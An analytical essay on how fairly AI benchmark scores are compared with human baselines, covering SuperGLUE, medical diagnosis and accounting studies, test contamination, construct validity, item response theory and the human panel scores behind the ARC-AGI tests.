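Declerck and colleagues consider the most glaring problem to be that people and systems were tested on different sets of items. On BoolQ, people answered 100 questions and the systems answered 3,245. If the 100 questions were a random sample, the smaller number only makes the human score less certain. The standard error for the human score of 89% is about 3 points, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance.

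Low pay is more likely to push the result in one direction, since people who earn $3.60 an hour have a reason to hurry. Declerck and colleagues suggest that this helped the machines on ReCoRD. That's a reasonable guess, but nobody varied the pay for the same task, so we can't tell how much it lowered people's scores. Pay also can't explain every machine win, because machines won three of the six tests on which people earned $23.75 and lost the other three.

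SQuAD hurried people more directly. Its first version advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, which leaves 24 seconds to read each question and find the answer. It then took one worker's answer as the human answer and marked it against other workers' answers. Someone who highlighted a slightly longer phrase than the others could lose credit for a sensible answer.

Some answer keys contained errors. One MultiRC question asks what affects an object's change in motion, and in the key "Mass of the object" is correct but "The object's mass" is incorrect. A BoolQ question asks whether a player can be substituted twice in football. The answer in the key is yes, although the passage is about how many substitutions a team may make. Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen, and on three of them most people disagreed with the key. According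 to the key for one of those three, "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces". The six items weren't chosen at random, so this doesn't mean that half of WiC's answers are wrong.

Errors in the answer key lower people's scores more than machines'. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a person who answers every item correctly scores 90%. A machine trained on items with the same kinds of errors can learn to reproduce them and score higher. Declerck and colleagues cite some evidence of this from GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. When researchers kept only the items on which all five human judges agreed, people's results improved relative to the machines' by more than 3 points on average. Part of that gain is inevitable, because removing items that people disagree on raises the human score. But on some tests the machines' scores fell, although the remaining items should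 have been clearer. This suggests that the machines had relied on quirks in the data.

Some conditions favored people. For the six best-paid tests, SuperGLUE used only workers who had performed at or above the median in training, and it combined five workers' answers by majority vote, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. The systems had an advantage too, because their makers had trained them specifically for these tests. ChatGPT, which had no such training, scored 58 on COPA, while the best system scored 99.4.

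Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman. They also admit that they can't claim humans were still better, because nobody had run the comparison properly. Their criticism doesn't automatically apply to today's models, which are far more capable than those of early 2023.

### Doctors without textbooks

Microsoft researchers made a more realistic comparison in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They built a test from more than 300 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each participant, human or machine, has to ask questions and order tests step by step before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly in one configuration and 85.5% in another, while a group of generalist physicians averaged 20%. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced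 a success rate "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. According to Fortune (2025), the company claimed that its system exceeded "any individual physician" in many aspects of clinical reasoning.

The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or generative AI. Microsoft AI acknowledges that they might use all of these in normal practice, but says it wanted a fair comparison with raw human performance. If the machine couldn't look anything up either, the rule was the same for both sides, but it was still harder on the doctors, because a language model takes in a great deal of medical writing during training and has less need to look things up. The ban on colleagues is harder to defend, because MAI-DxO works by simulating a panel of physicians, which gave it a substitute for the consultation the doctors were denied.

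Normal resources would probably not have reversed the result, but they could have narrowed the gap. MAI-DxO scored about four times as high as the doctors. If normal resources had doubled the doctors' score to 40%, the system's score would have been about twice theirs, and if they had tripled it to 60%, less than one and a half times. A generalist would also normally refer a baffling case to a specialist, which the test didn't allow. The study is good evidence that the system is better at these cases than a generalist working alone from memory. It doesn't support the claim about any individual physician, because the doctors who took part were generalists and cases like these often go to specialists.

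### Accountants without colleagues

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 1 October 2026) reports a study by Mercor in which 12 accountants did simplified versions of four tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and produce a table of results. Barton calls them junior accountants, though all were licensed and they had about five and a half years of experience on average. They scored about 37% on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

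The small number of accountants isn't a serious problem here. If their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average would be about 6 points, far less than the machine's 63-point lead. Even the best accountant did worse than the machine. The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation, because four tasks can't represent accounting.

The task writers also originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, so they added requirements that are easy to miss and that build on one another. If a final table depends on ten figures and an accountant gets each one right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. If a colleague checks the work and catches half the mistakes, that rises to 60%. Mercor's accountants had no colleague to ask and didn't know the company, and Barton admits that both made the tasks harder. The task writers had expected juniors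 to average 30% and mid-level accountants 55%, so 37% is not a sign that the participants were careless.

Claude's perfect score depends on the simplification. On the full benchmark, the best model passed 56.4% of the experts' criteria, according to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*. Claude's 100% therefore shows only that it could do these four tasks and doesn't establish that it had mastered the full benchmark.

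Mercor sells evaluation work and makes harder tests, so it could benefit from a finding that AI has outgrown tests of ordinary human work. Barton argues that new benchmarks should measure tasks that people couldn't previously do. But he also states most of the study's weaknesses himself, and says it doesn't show that accountants are replaceable. An independent replication would be more useful than further speculation about Mercor's motives. For now, the study provides convincing evidence about careful searching through files by someone working alone, but little evidence about the rest of an accountant's job, such as talking to clients.

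### Identical conditions or normal ones

"The same conditions" could mean that both sides get exactly the same treatment, or that each side works as it normally would. Identical treatment rules out some explanations for a difference in performance. If neither side may use the internet, for example, unequal access can't explain the result. But identical treatment can also be absurd. Claude needed less than ten minutes for each accounting task, and a ten-minute limit for the accountants would have mostly measured how fast they could type. Some conditions, such as hourly pay, have no counterpart for a language model, because pay won't make it try harder.

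Normal conditions are usually better for practical decisions. A hospital needs to know how often patients get the right diagnosis now, how often they would get it with the machine, and what each would cost. It doesn't need to know how its doctors would perform without the library. The cost of the doctors' diagnoses has to include the time of the colleagues they consult, or it will be understated. If a machine shows an ability only in a laboratory, with a carefully adjusted harness, the hospital can't use that ability until it can run the same harness.

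Normal conditions are harder to define. A village doctor may have no specialist to ask, unlike a doctor at a university hospital. Many professionals now use AI at work, so a baseline under normal conditions may no longer be purely human. Mercor set out to measure how much AI helps accountants, but gave up because the models alone scored 100%, leaving no room for improvement.

Neither meaning quite suits claims about underlying ability. Firestone's approach is to remove whatever obstructs each side, which may mean treating the two differently, as with the patches of photographs. Researchers then have to decide which demands of a test are part of the ability and which only obstruct it. Demands on memory are an obstacle in a test of grammar but part of the ability in a test of memory. Researchers should decide this before they see the scores, because afterwards it's tempting to dismiss the losing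 side's problems as obstacles.

Researchers can also measure the effect of a condition. Microsoft could have chosen half of its doctors at random and let them use textbooks and consult colleagues. The difference in scores between the two halves would have shown roughly how much of the 60-point gap came from the restrictions.

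## Whether a test measures the same ability in people and in machines

Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly follow a film, remember what a client said last week and learn the rules of a new card game. The exam tests none of these abilities, but people infer them without thinking and are usually right. The same inference about a machine can be badly wrong, even if the machine took the exam under fair conditions.

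### Why one test score predicts others

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. Later researchers found the same pattern in many populations and cultures, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Psychologists summarise it as a general factor, or *g*, which is the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores and predicts job performance, education and health.

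Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. People who score two standard deviations above the mean in vocabulary, ahead of about 98% of the population, will average one standard deviation above the mean in arithmetic, ahead of about 84%. That is a useful prediction, although many individuals will do much better or worse.

Psychologists disagree about why the scores correlate. Some believe that one capacity, such as the speed of the brain, helps with every test. Others believe that each test draws on many small skills, some of which other tests also use, in which case *g* only summarizes the scores and causes nothing. Under either explanation, a score on one test helps predict scores on others, but only for people like those in the data. A brain injury can destroy someone's memory for new events and leave their vocabulary intact, so judging their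 memory from a vocabulary test would be badly misleading.

Benchmark scores correlate across language models too. Krakauer compiled scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 with results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variance. This factor looks stronger than the human one, but much of it probably reflects progress over time. Krakauer notes that later models beat earlier ones at everything, much as sixteen-year-olds beat six-year-olds at spelling and the high jump. Models also learn from much of the same text, and companies tune them for well-known benchmarks. Among models from the latest period, the factor accounted for 64% of the variance on four benchmarks, but that figure comes from only four models.

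These correlations help us guess which of two models will do better on another written test. But all five core benchmarks consist of written questions, so we can't infer from the correlations whether a model that answers them well can also read an X-ray or remember yesterday's conversation.

### Questions in the training data

A machine's score may not even predict how well it answers new questions of the same kind. Contamination occurs when the machine's training data include the test questions, or very similar ones, so that its score overstates its ability. Suppose the invented machine that scored 70% had memorised the answers to 40% of the questions and could work out half of the rest. It would score 40% + 30% = 70% on this test but only 50% on a new one. People can memorise past papers too, but they read far less than a machine is trained on, and examiners can keep a new paper secret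 until the exam.

Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, cite researchers who searched a large open collection of training text for eight-word strings from the questions in MedQA, a public medical benchmark. They detected 99.21% of the questions this way. Medical questions share many stock phrases, so many fewer may appear in the collection in full. Evaluators can reword public questions, but Cirkel and colleagues warn that this can make contamination (the presence of test questions in training data) harder to detect.

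Researchers got 7,485 questions directly from the institute that sets Germany's medical licensing exams, which restricts access to them. On questions without pictures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.6% on the first exam and 98.9% on the second, while students averaged 71% and 75%. Restricted access reduces the risk that the model saw the questions in training, but some are available to students on study platforms. Still, memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of a lead this large.

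### Tests and the abilities in their names

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A benchmark called "social reasoning" may not test social reasoning. Drew McDermott called such hopeful names "wishful mnemonics". For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 32% compared the models with a human baseline. The 53% is a generous count because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured what users want. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat inconsistent. When they coded 46 papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

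A test can be valid for people and much less so for machines. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, the mathematics exam on which OpenAI tested o1. Students sit it without a calculator, so the problems use numbers that are easy to handle. A student who solves them could also solve versions with larger numbers, given time, but a language model may do worse on those.

The Sally–Anne test from child psychology is another example. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who say that Sally will look for it in the basket understand that someone can hold a false belief. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, argue that the question and its answer were probably in language models' training data, whereas four-year-olds haven't read about the test. Psychologists also designed the test to show when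 children reach one milestone, and understanding other minds involves much more. A review that Ying and colleagues cite counted 220 tasks and measures for it.

#### Do people agree with the official answers?

Ying and colleagues also checked the answer keys of existing benchmarks. For the first version of their study, they drew 30 items at random from each of ten benchmarks, many of them about language and social understanding. They recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each person the items from one benchmark. Participants answered on a slider from 1 to 100, so they could express degrees of agreement. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the official answer to an item, and on 80 of the 300 items, fewer than half agreed with it.

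A revised version of the study covers nine benchmarks and 2,685 answers. Agreement with the answer key averaged about 70%. It was highest, at 88%, for simple ethical questions and lowest, at 45%, for judging whether a comment is supportive, unsupportive or neutral. Random answers to a question with three options would match the key a third of the time, so 45% is above chance, although Ying and colleagues describe it as below.

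Some of the official answers look wrong. One answer key labels the comment "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, while most participants found it more supportive than unsupportive. Other items have no single right answer. For example, people split over whether "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic. Some participants may also have answered carelessly, so we can't attribute all of the disagreement to the answer keys.

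If people disagree with the answer key to a mathematics test, we can check the mathematics, but for questions about irony or moral permissibility there is often nothing to check except what other people think. As on SuperGLUE, a machine could outscore people on such questions just by learning the opinions of whoever wrote the key.

### Equal scores and equal ability

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that relate a test taker's ability to their chance of answering each item correctly. It lets us state exactly what it would mean for a test to work the same way in people and machines. The two-parameter version is:

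P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability of a correct answer.
- θ (theta) is the test taker's ability. Researchers usually set the average of the reference group at 0 and its standard deviation at 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Take someone one standard deviation above average (θ = 1) and an item with b = 0 and a = 1. Then P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or about 73%. If a were 2, it would be 88%. (This version ignores lucky guesses, so researchers often add a third parameter for multiple-choice tests.)

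A test has measurement invariance between people and machines if every item has the same a and b for both. Equal scores then mean equal ability, apart from chance. An item whose a or b differs between the two groups shows differential item functioning, meaning that a person and a machine of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose the item above has a difficulty of 0 for people but 2 for machines. A person with θ = 1 still has a 73% chance of answering correctly, while a machine with θ = 1 has a 27% chance.

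Such differences can cancel out in the total score. The next table shows results from another invented test, with equal numbers of four kinds of items.

| Kind of item | Average adult | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Define a rare word | 30% | 90% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 80% |
| Read the time from a drawing of a clock | 90% | 40% |
| Recall a picture from an hour ago | 80% | 30% |
| Whole test | 60% | 60% |

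The machine looks exactly as able as the average adult, although its scores aren't close to the adult's on any of the four parts. If the test's author drops the pictures from an hour ago, the machine scores 70% and the adult 53%, but if the author drops the rare words instead, the machine scores 50% and the adult 70%.

In the first of the German medical exams, Mistral Large 3, a model from the French company Mistral, scored 94% on questions without pictures, while students averaged 71%. On questions with pictures, the model scored 46% and students 64%. Only 520 of the 3,747 questions had pictures, so the model did far better than students overall. With the same scores on each type of question, students would have scored higher overall if more than about 56% of the questions had included pictures.

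#### Looking for items that work differently

Statisticians look for differential item functioning by comparing people from two groups who have similar estimated ability and identifying items on which one group does unexpectedly well. According to *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), this takes at least hundreds, if not thousands, of test takers in each group for each item. Recruiting that many people is expensive but possible. It is much harder to find enough independent language models, because so many are variants of one another.

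A second problem would remain even with more data. P depends on the difference between θ and b, so if every item were one unit easier for machines than for people, the results would be the same as if the machines had one more unit of ability. The analysis can identify items that are out of line with the rest of the test, but it can't show that the test as a whole means the same thing in both groups. For that, researchers need at least a few items they have independent reasons to trust. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, says that item response theory could put people and models on one scale but that this potential is "largely untapped".

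Much of the formal evidence on people and language models comes from personality questionnaires, not ability tests. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk and compared their answers with those of large human samples. A tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option, whatever the question, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation among models, compared with 9% to 16% among people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which three models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that psychologists find in people.

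The scores also predict behaviour poorly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match what the models did in practical tasks and sometimes pointed in the opposite direction.

These results may not extend to exams, because agreeing too readily won't make a person or a model better at arithmetic. A habit of choosing option B could affect a multiple-choice score, but evaluators can detect it by shuffling the options.

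### A theory of human intelligence applied to machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores models on ten abilities, worth ten points each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built that theory from more than a century of correlations between test scores. It places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom.

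| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition gives scores only for these two models, so 57% is not a current figure. Like Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles, the table is more informative than a single exam score. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A healthy person with that profile would be very unusual, so what we know about people's abilities is a poor guide to GPT-5's.

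The same gap is a reason to doubt that the theory applies to machines at all. Psychologists derived these ten abilities from how test scores correlate among people, and scores might group quite differently among machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of evidence from people can show that the adapted tests measure the same property in a machine. Ying and colleagues want researchers to check whether scores from the models they test group the way human scores do.

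Some of the ten also make more sense for machines than others. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) consider "reasoning" and "comprehension" meaningful for AI but find "working memory" and "processing speed" not very insightful. In people, speed on simple tasks is informative partly because it correlates with other abilities, but a model can become faster just by running on better chips.

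Equal weights also cause problems. Reynolds (2025) notes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with 90% on speed would collect nine points even if it could remember nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, admit that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. How the scores are combined matters even more than the weights, since GPT-5 would get zero if we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them.

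Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, which most graduates haven't. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean 57% of a typical graduate's ability.

The table works better as a criterion-referenced list of what a system can and can't do. It matters whether an assistant can recall what its user said last week, whatever psychologists call the ability. Evaluators still have to decide what counts. Hendrycks and colleagues consider rereading a huge amount of text a workaround for a lack of long-term memory, one that takes a lot of computation and fails over weeks of work. A user with a short project might never notice the difference between this workaround and long-term memory.

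### Whether people and machines find the same questions hard

An exam for people would be a fairly good test for machines if machines failed mostly on the questions that people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that they do, at least when researchers measure difficulty carefully. They tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and geography. They used a human study to convert features of the questions, such as the number of carried digits in a sum, into the percentage of people they expected to fail. As that percentage rose, the models' accuracy clearly fell, and the correlations were high for every family of models and every task except one family's additions.

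The models still made mistakes on very easy questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. These models' error rates are now out of date. The strong correlations also come from a very wide range of difficulty, from three-letter to twenty-letter anagrams. Most exams cover a narrower range, where the relationship will probably look weaker.

The 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues went further and predicted success on individual questions. A language model rated the demands of 16,108 questions on 18 scales, which Romero and colleagues later used for their world scale. Comparing a question's demands with a model's abilities helps predict whether the model will succeed and explain why. For example, a model that has reached only level 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that requires level 4. Across 15 models, predictions from these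 ratings were better than those from rival methods, especially on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that machine failures follow patterns people can understand, but weaker evidence that people and machines fail on the same questions, because the scales describe what a question demands, not how many people get it wrong.

The German exams allow a more direct comparison, with results from almost 120,000 exam sittings. For questions without pictures, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was only 0.32 on the first exam and 0.33 on the second. The best models made so few mistakes that their results contain little information about difficulty, which probably lowers these correlations. On the first exam, Cirkel and colleagues found 128 questions that no more than 30% of students got right and 93 that at least two top models got wrong. Only 12 questions were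 in both sets, though chance alone would have produced about four. The 93 questions were also harder than usual for students, who averaged 56% on them and 71% on all questions without pictures.

Other results are also mixed. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language and found a correlation of 0.52 between their scores. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of how models grade short answers, found no reliable relationship. But it measured difficulty by how often human graders disagreed, which may reflect vague marking rules more than hard questions.

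The puzzles that people find easy are not always the ones that models find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit" in word puzzles, while models missed each of them 98% of the time. *The Shared Word* (2026), which uses Dutch word puzzles, reports that models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgements were wrong. The researchers inspected those puzzles but could not pinpoint a single cause.

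Language models are also bad at estimating what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that GPT-5's estimates of how difficult questions were for students had a correlation of only 0.34 with the real difficulties. The models tested agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and the advanced ones overestimated what students could do. If the models behind Romero and colleagues' world scale make the same mistake, the scale sets the human standard too high. Averaging several models' estimates wouldn't help much, because they tend to be wrong in the same way.

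## Turning many people's results into one human score

Suppose five people attempt the same ten yes-or-no puzzles. A tick marks each puzzle that a person got right.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 90% |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | 70% |
| Cleo | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | ✓ | 70% |
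| Dan | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Eve | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | | | | 20% |

We could report any of these as the human score:

- the mean, 62%
- the median, or the score of the person in the middle, 70%
- the best person's score, 90%
- the score of a majority vote, 60%, because at least three of the five got six puzzles right
- the panel score, 100%, because at least two people got every puzzle right

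A panel score is the share of tasks that at least a set number of people (here, two) solved. Nobody in the table got all ten right, so the panel's 100% isn't any one person's score. A machine that got eight right would be 18 points above the mean and 20 points below the panel.

### What each number is good for

The mean predicts the share of puzzles that would be solved if each were given to a randomly chosen member of the group. It is sensitive to low scorers like Eve, without whom it rises from 62% to 72.5% while the median stays at 70%. If Eve clicked through the puzzles without reading them, we should probably leave her out, but if one adult in five really finds them that hard, she belongs in the average. The median is better for finding out whether a machine beats most people.

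A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right 94% of the time. SuperGLUE combined crowd workers' answers this way. But voting makes results worse on questions that most people get wrong. If each of the five has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

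Panel scores rise even faster. If ten testers try a task that only one person in five can solve, there is an 11% chance that none of them solves it and a 27% chance that exactly one does, which leaves a 62% chance that at least two do. With 20 testers, that last chance rises to 93%. A set of tasks can therefore have a panel score of 100% and still contain many that most people can't do.

### The first ARC-AGI test

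The best-known panel scores come from ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs it. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple ideas, such as counting and symmetry, and require no specialised knowledge.

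*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. In *H-ARC* (2024), a much larger study of the public tasks, 1,729 crowd workers each received five tasks and had three attempts at each. They averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the harder evaluation tasks. Yet 98.8% of the tasks in both sets were each solved by at least one worker. The same workers' results can therefore give a human score of 64% or 99% on the evaluation tasks.

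The two testers were probably much better than average at such puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, write that people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution could solve over 97% of the tasks. They also say that the private tasks have generally proved harder than the public evaluation tasks, so easier tasks don't explain the testers' lead over the crowd workers.

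The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, scored 20%, and the best systems were still at about 34% in early 2024. Late that year a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task and 88% at $20,000 per task. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first time a machine passed the "nominal human baseline". The 88% was far above the average crowd worker's score but about ten points below the two testers' scores. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% on its medium setting, below even the crowd workers' average.

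### What 100% meant on ARC-AGI-2

For the second version, ARC Prize tested 407 people in person. It paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they got right. A candidate task advanced only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. For tasks with more than one test grid, it was enough for two people to each solve one of the grids. Chollet and colleagues add that two testers completed every task in the final evaluation sets. ARC Prize then listed the human score as 100%.

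Several figures for the average tester are also in circulation, and they cover different tasks.

| Average | What it counts | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | People who solved a task, as a share of those who tried it | The 120 semi-private tasks, on which ARC Prize tests commercial models |
| 60% | Average human score on ARC Prize's website | Unclear |
| 62% | Successful attempts at individual test grids | All candidates, including those ARC Prize dropped |
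| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids | Tasks that ARC Prize kept |
| 75% | The success rate on each task, averaged over tasks | Tasks that ARC Prize kept |

The 53% is a critic's estimate. A chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper suggests that about 4.8 people solved the average semi-private task, and ARC Prize says that nine or ten people tried each task on average. Dividing 4.8 by 9 gives 53%, and dividing it by 10 gives 48%, so 53% is at the top of the range.

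The 75% is higher partly because of how the averaging works. Suppose both people who try one task solve it, and five of the ten who try another solve that one. The average of the two success rates is 75%, but seven of the 12 attempts succeed, which is 58%. ARC Prize also put the tasks that most people solved easily into a public training set, which probably raises the 75%. The 53% is the best of these figures to compare with machine scores, because it covers the tasks that the machines attempted.

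The score may still understate what the testers could do. Chollet and colleagues counted any task that someone looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a task skipped after that counted as a failure. Testers had reason to skip hard tasks and look for easier ones, because the session had a time limit and each solved task paid $5.

ARC Prize's selection rule works in the opposite direction. If one person in five can solve a task, two in ten testers will solve it on average. But ARC Prize drops the task if fewer than two do, and in the remaining cases the average is about 2.8. The published results would then make it look as if 28% of people can solve the task when only 20% can.

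In May 2025, no model in Chollet and colleagues' results scored above 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so it hardly mattered whether the human score was taken to be 53% or 100%. It mattered a great deal when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 53%, which was either about as good as the average tester or just over halfway to human level. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think later scored 85%, above all the averages in the table but 15 points below the 100% human score.

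The panel score is a good way to check that tasks are possible, which was its original purpose. It is a poor comparison for a single machine's score, because the machine has to solve the tasks by itself. Machines can have panel scores too. In the 2020 competition, the best entry scored 20%, but 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one team.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. Players see a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody tells them the rules or the aim. Each game has several levels, which generally get harder.

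The abstract of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while the leading AI systems score below 1%. The percentages measure different things. The human figure is another panel score, meaning that for each game, at least two people completed every level. ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and gave them one attempt at each game they played. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, or about six per person, so probably no one tried more than a small part of the benchmark.

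ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games. This table shows some of them, with totals for all 25.

| Game | Plays | Times someone finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

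People finished the game in 42% of plays. If each game counts equally, the average is 45%, mainly because this gives less weight to lp85, a hard game with many plays. On 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. ARC Prize designed the public games to be easier than the private ones, so people may have finished the private games even less often.

On the other hand, 42% makes the players look worse than they were, because a player who fails only the last level counts the same as one who fails the first. Two of the 14 players finished all nine levels of bp35, but four more finished eight.

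### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a machine

A machine's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs. For each completed level:

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it takes 100 actions, it scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the machine can do any amount of reasoning between them. A machine that needs fewer actions than the baseline can score up to 115% on a level.

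Later levels count for more: level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times, and so on. Take a game with five levels and a baseline of 10 actions on each. A machine completes the first two levels in 10 actions each and the next two in 20 each, then fails the last. Its score is:

(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) / 15 ≈ 32%

It completed 80% of the levels and scored 32%. Even if it had been perfectly efficient, failing the last level would have limited it to 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

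At first, the human baseline was the second-best of the ten players. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level. Suppose five players complete a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions. The old baseline would be 15 and the new one 20, so a machine that takes 30 actions would score 44% instead of 25%. ARC Prize explained that on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the old baseline impossible to match. It also raised the limit on a level score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

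"Median player" is easy to misread, because the median leaves out everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies that if four or five players complete a level, the third-best is the baseline. When 14 people play and five finish the last level, its baseline is therefore the middle of those five, even though the median of all 14 players did not finish. If only two or three players complete a level, the new rule picks the same person as the second-best rule did.

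### The critics and ARC Prize's reply

Critics of ARC-AGI-3 argue that its design guarantees a large gap between human and machine scores. People score 100% by definition, because ARC Prize set the baseline from those who succeeded. It never reported what the average tester would score under the formula used for machines, though one critic estimated from the published charts that the average would be between 40% and 80%. The formula also squares the ratio and gives later levels more weight, which lowers the score of any machine slightly worse than the baseline. Critics also object that capping scores hides how far a machine exceeds human performance.

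*ARC-AGI-3* defends the formula by arguing that a system that blindly tries many moves shouldn't get much credit. Without squaring, a machine that needed twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%. Later levels get more weight because a player can sometimes pass the first one by chance. Without a limit, a machine that found a way to finish a 20-action level in two actions could distort the score for the whole game.

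These are reasonable answers about the formula, but the formula can't explain most of the gap at launch. The best model in the April results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize stops a machine when it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a completed level is worth at least (1/5)² = 4%. Opus 4.6 must therefore have completed at most 12.5% of the levels, counted by weight. A gentler formula could have raised its score, but not close to the human level.

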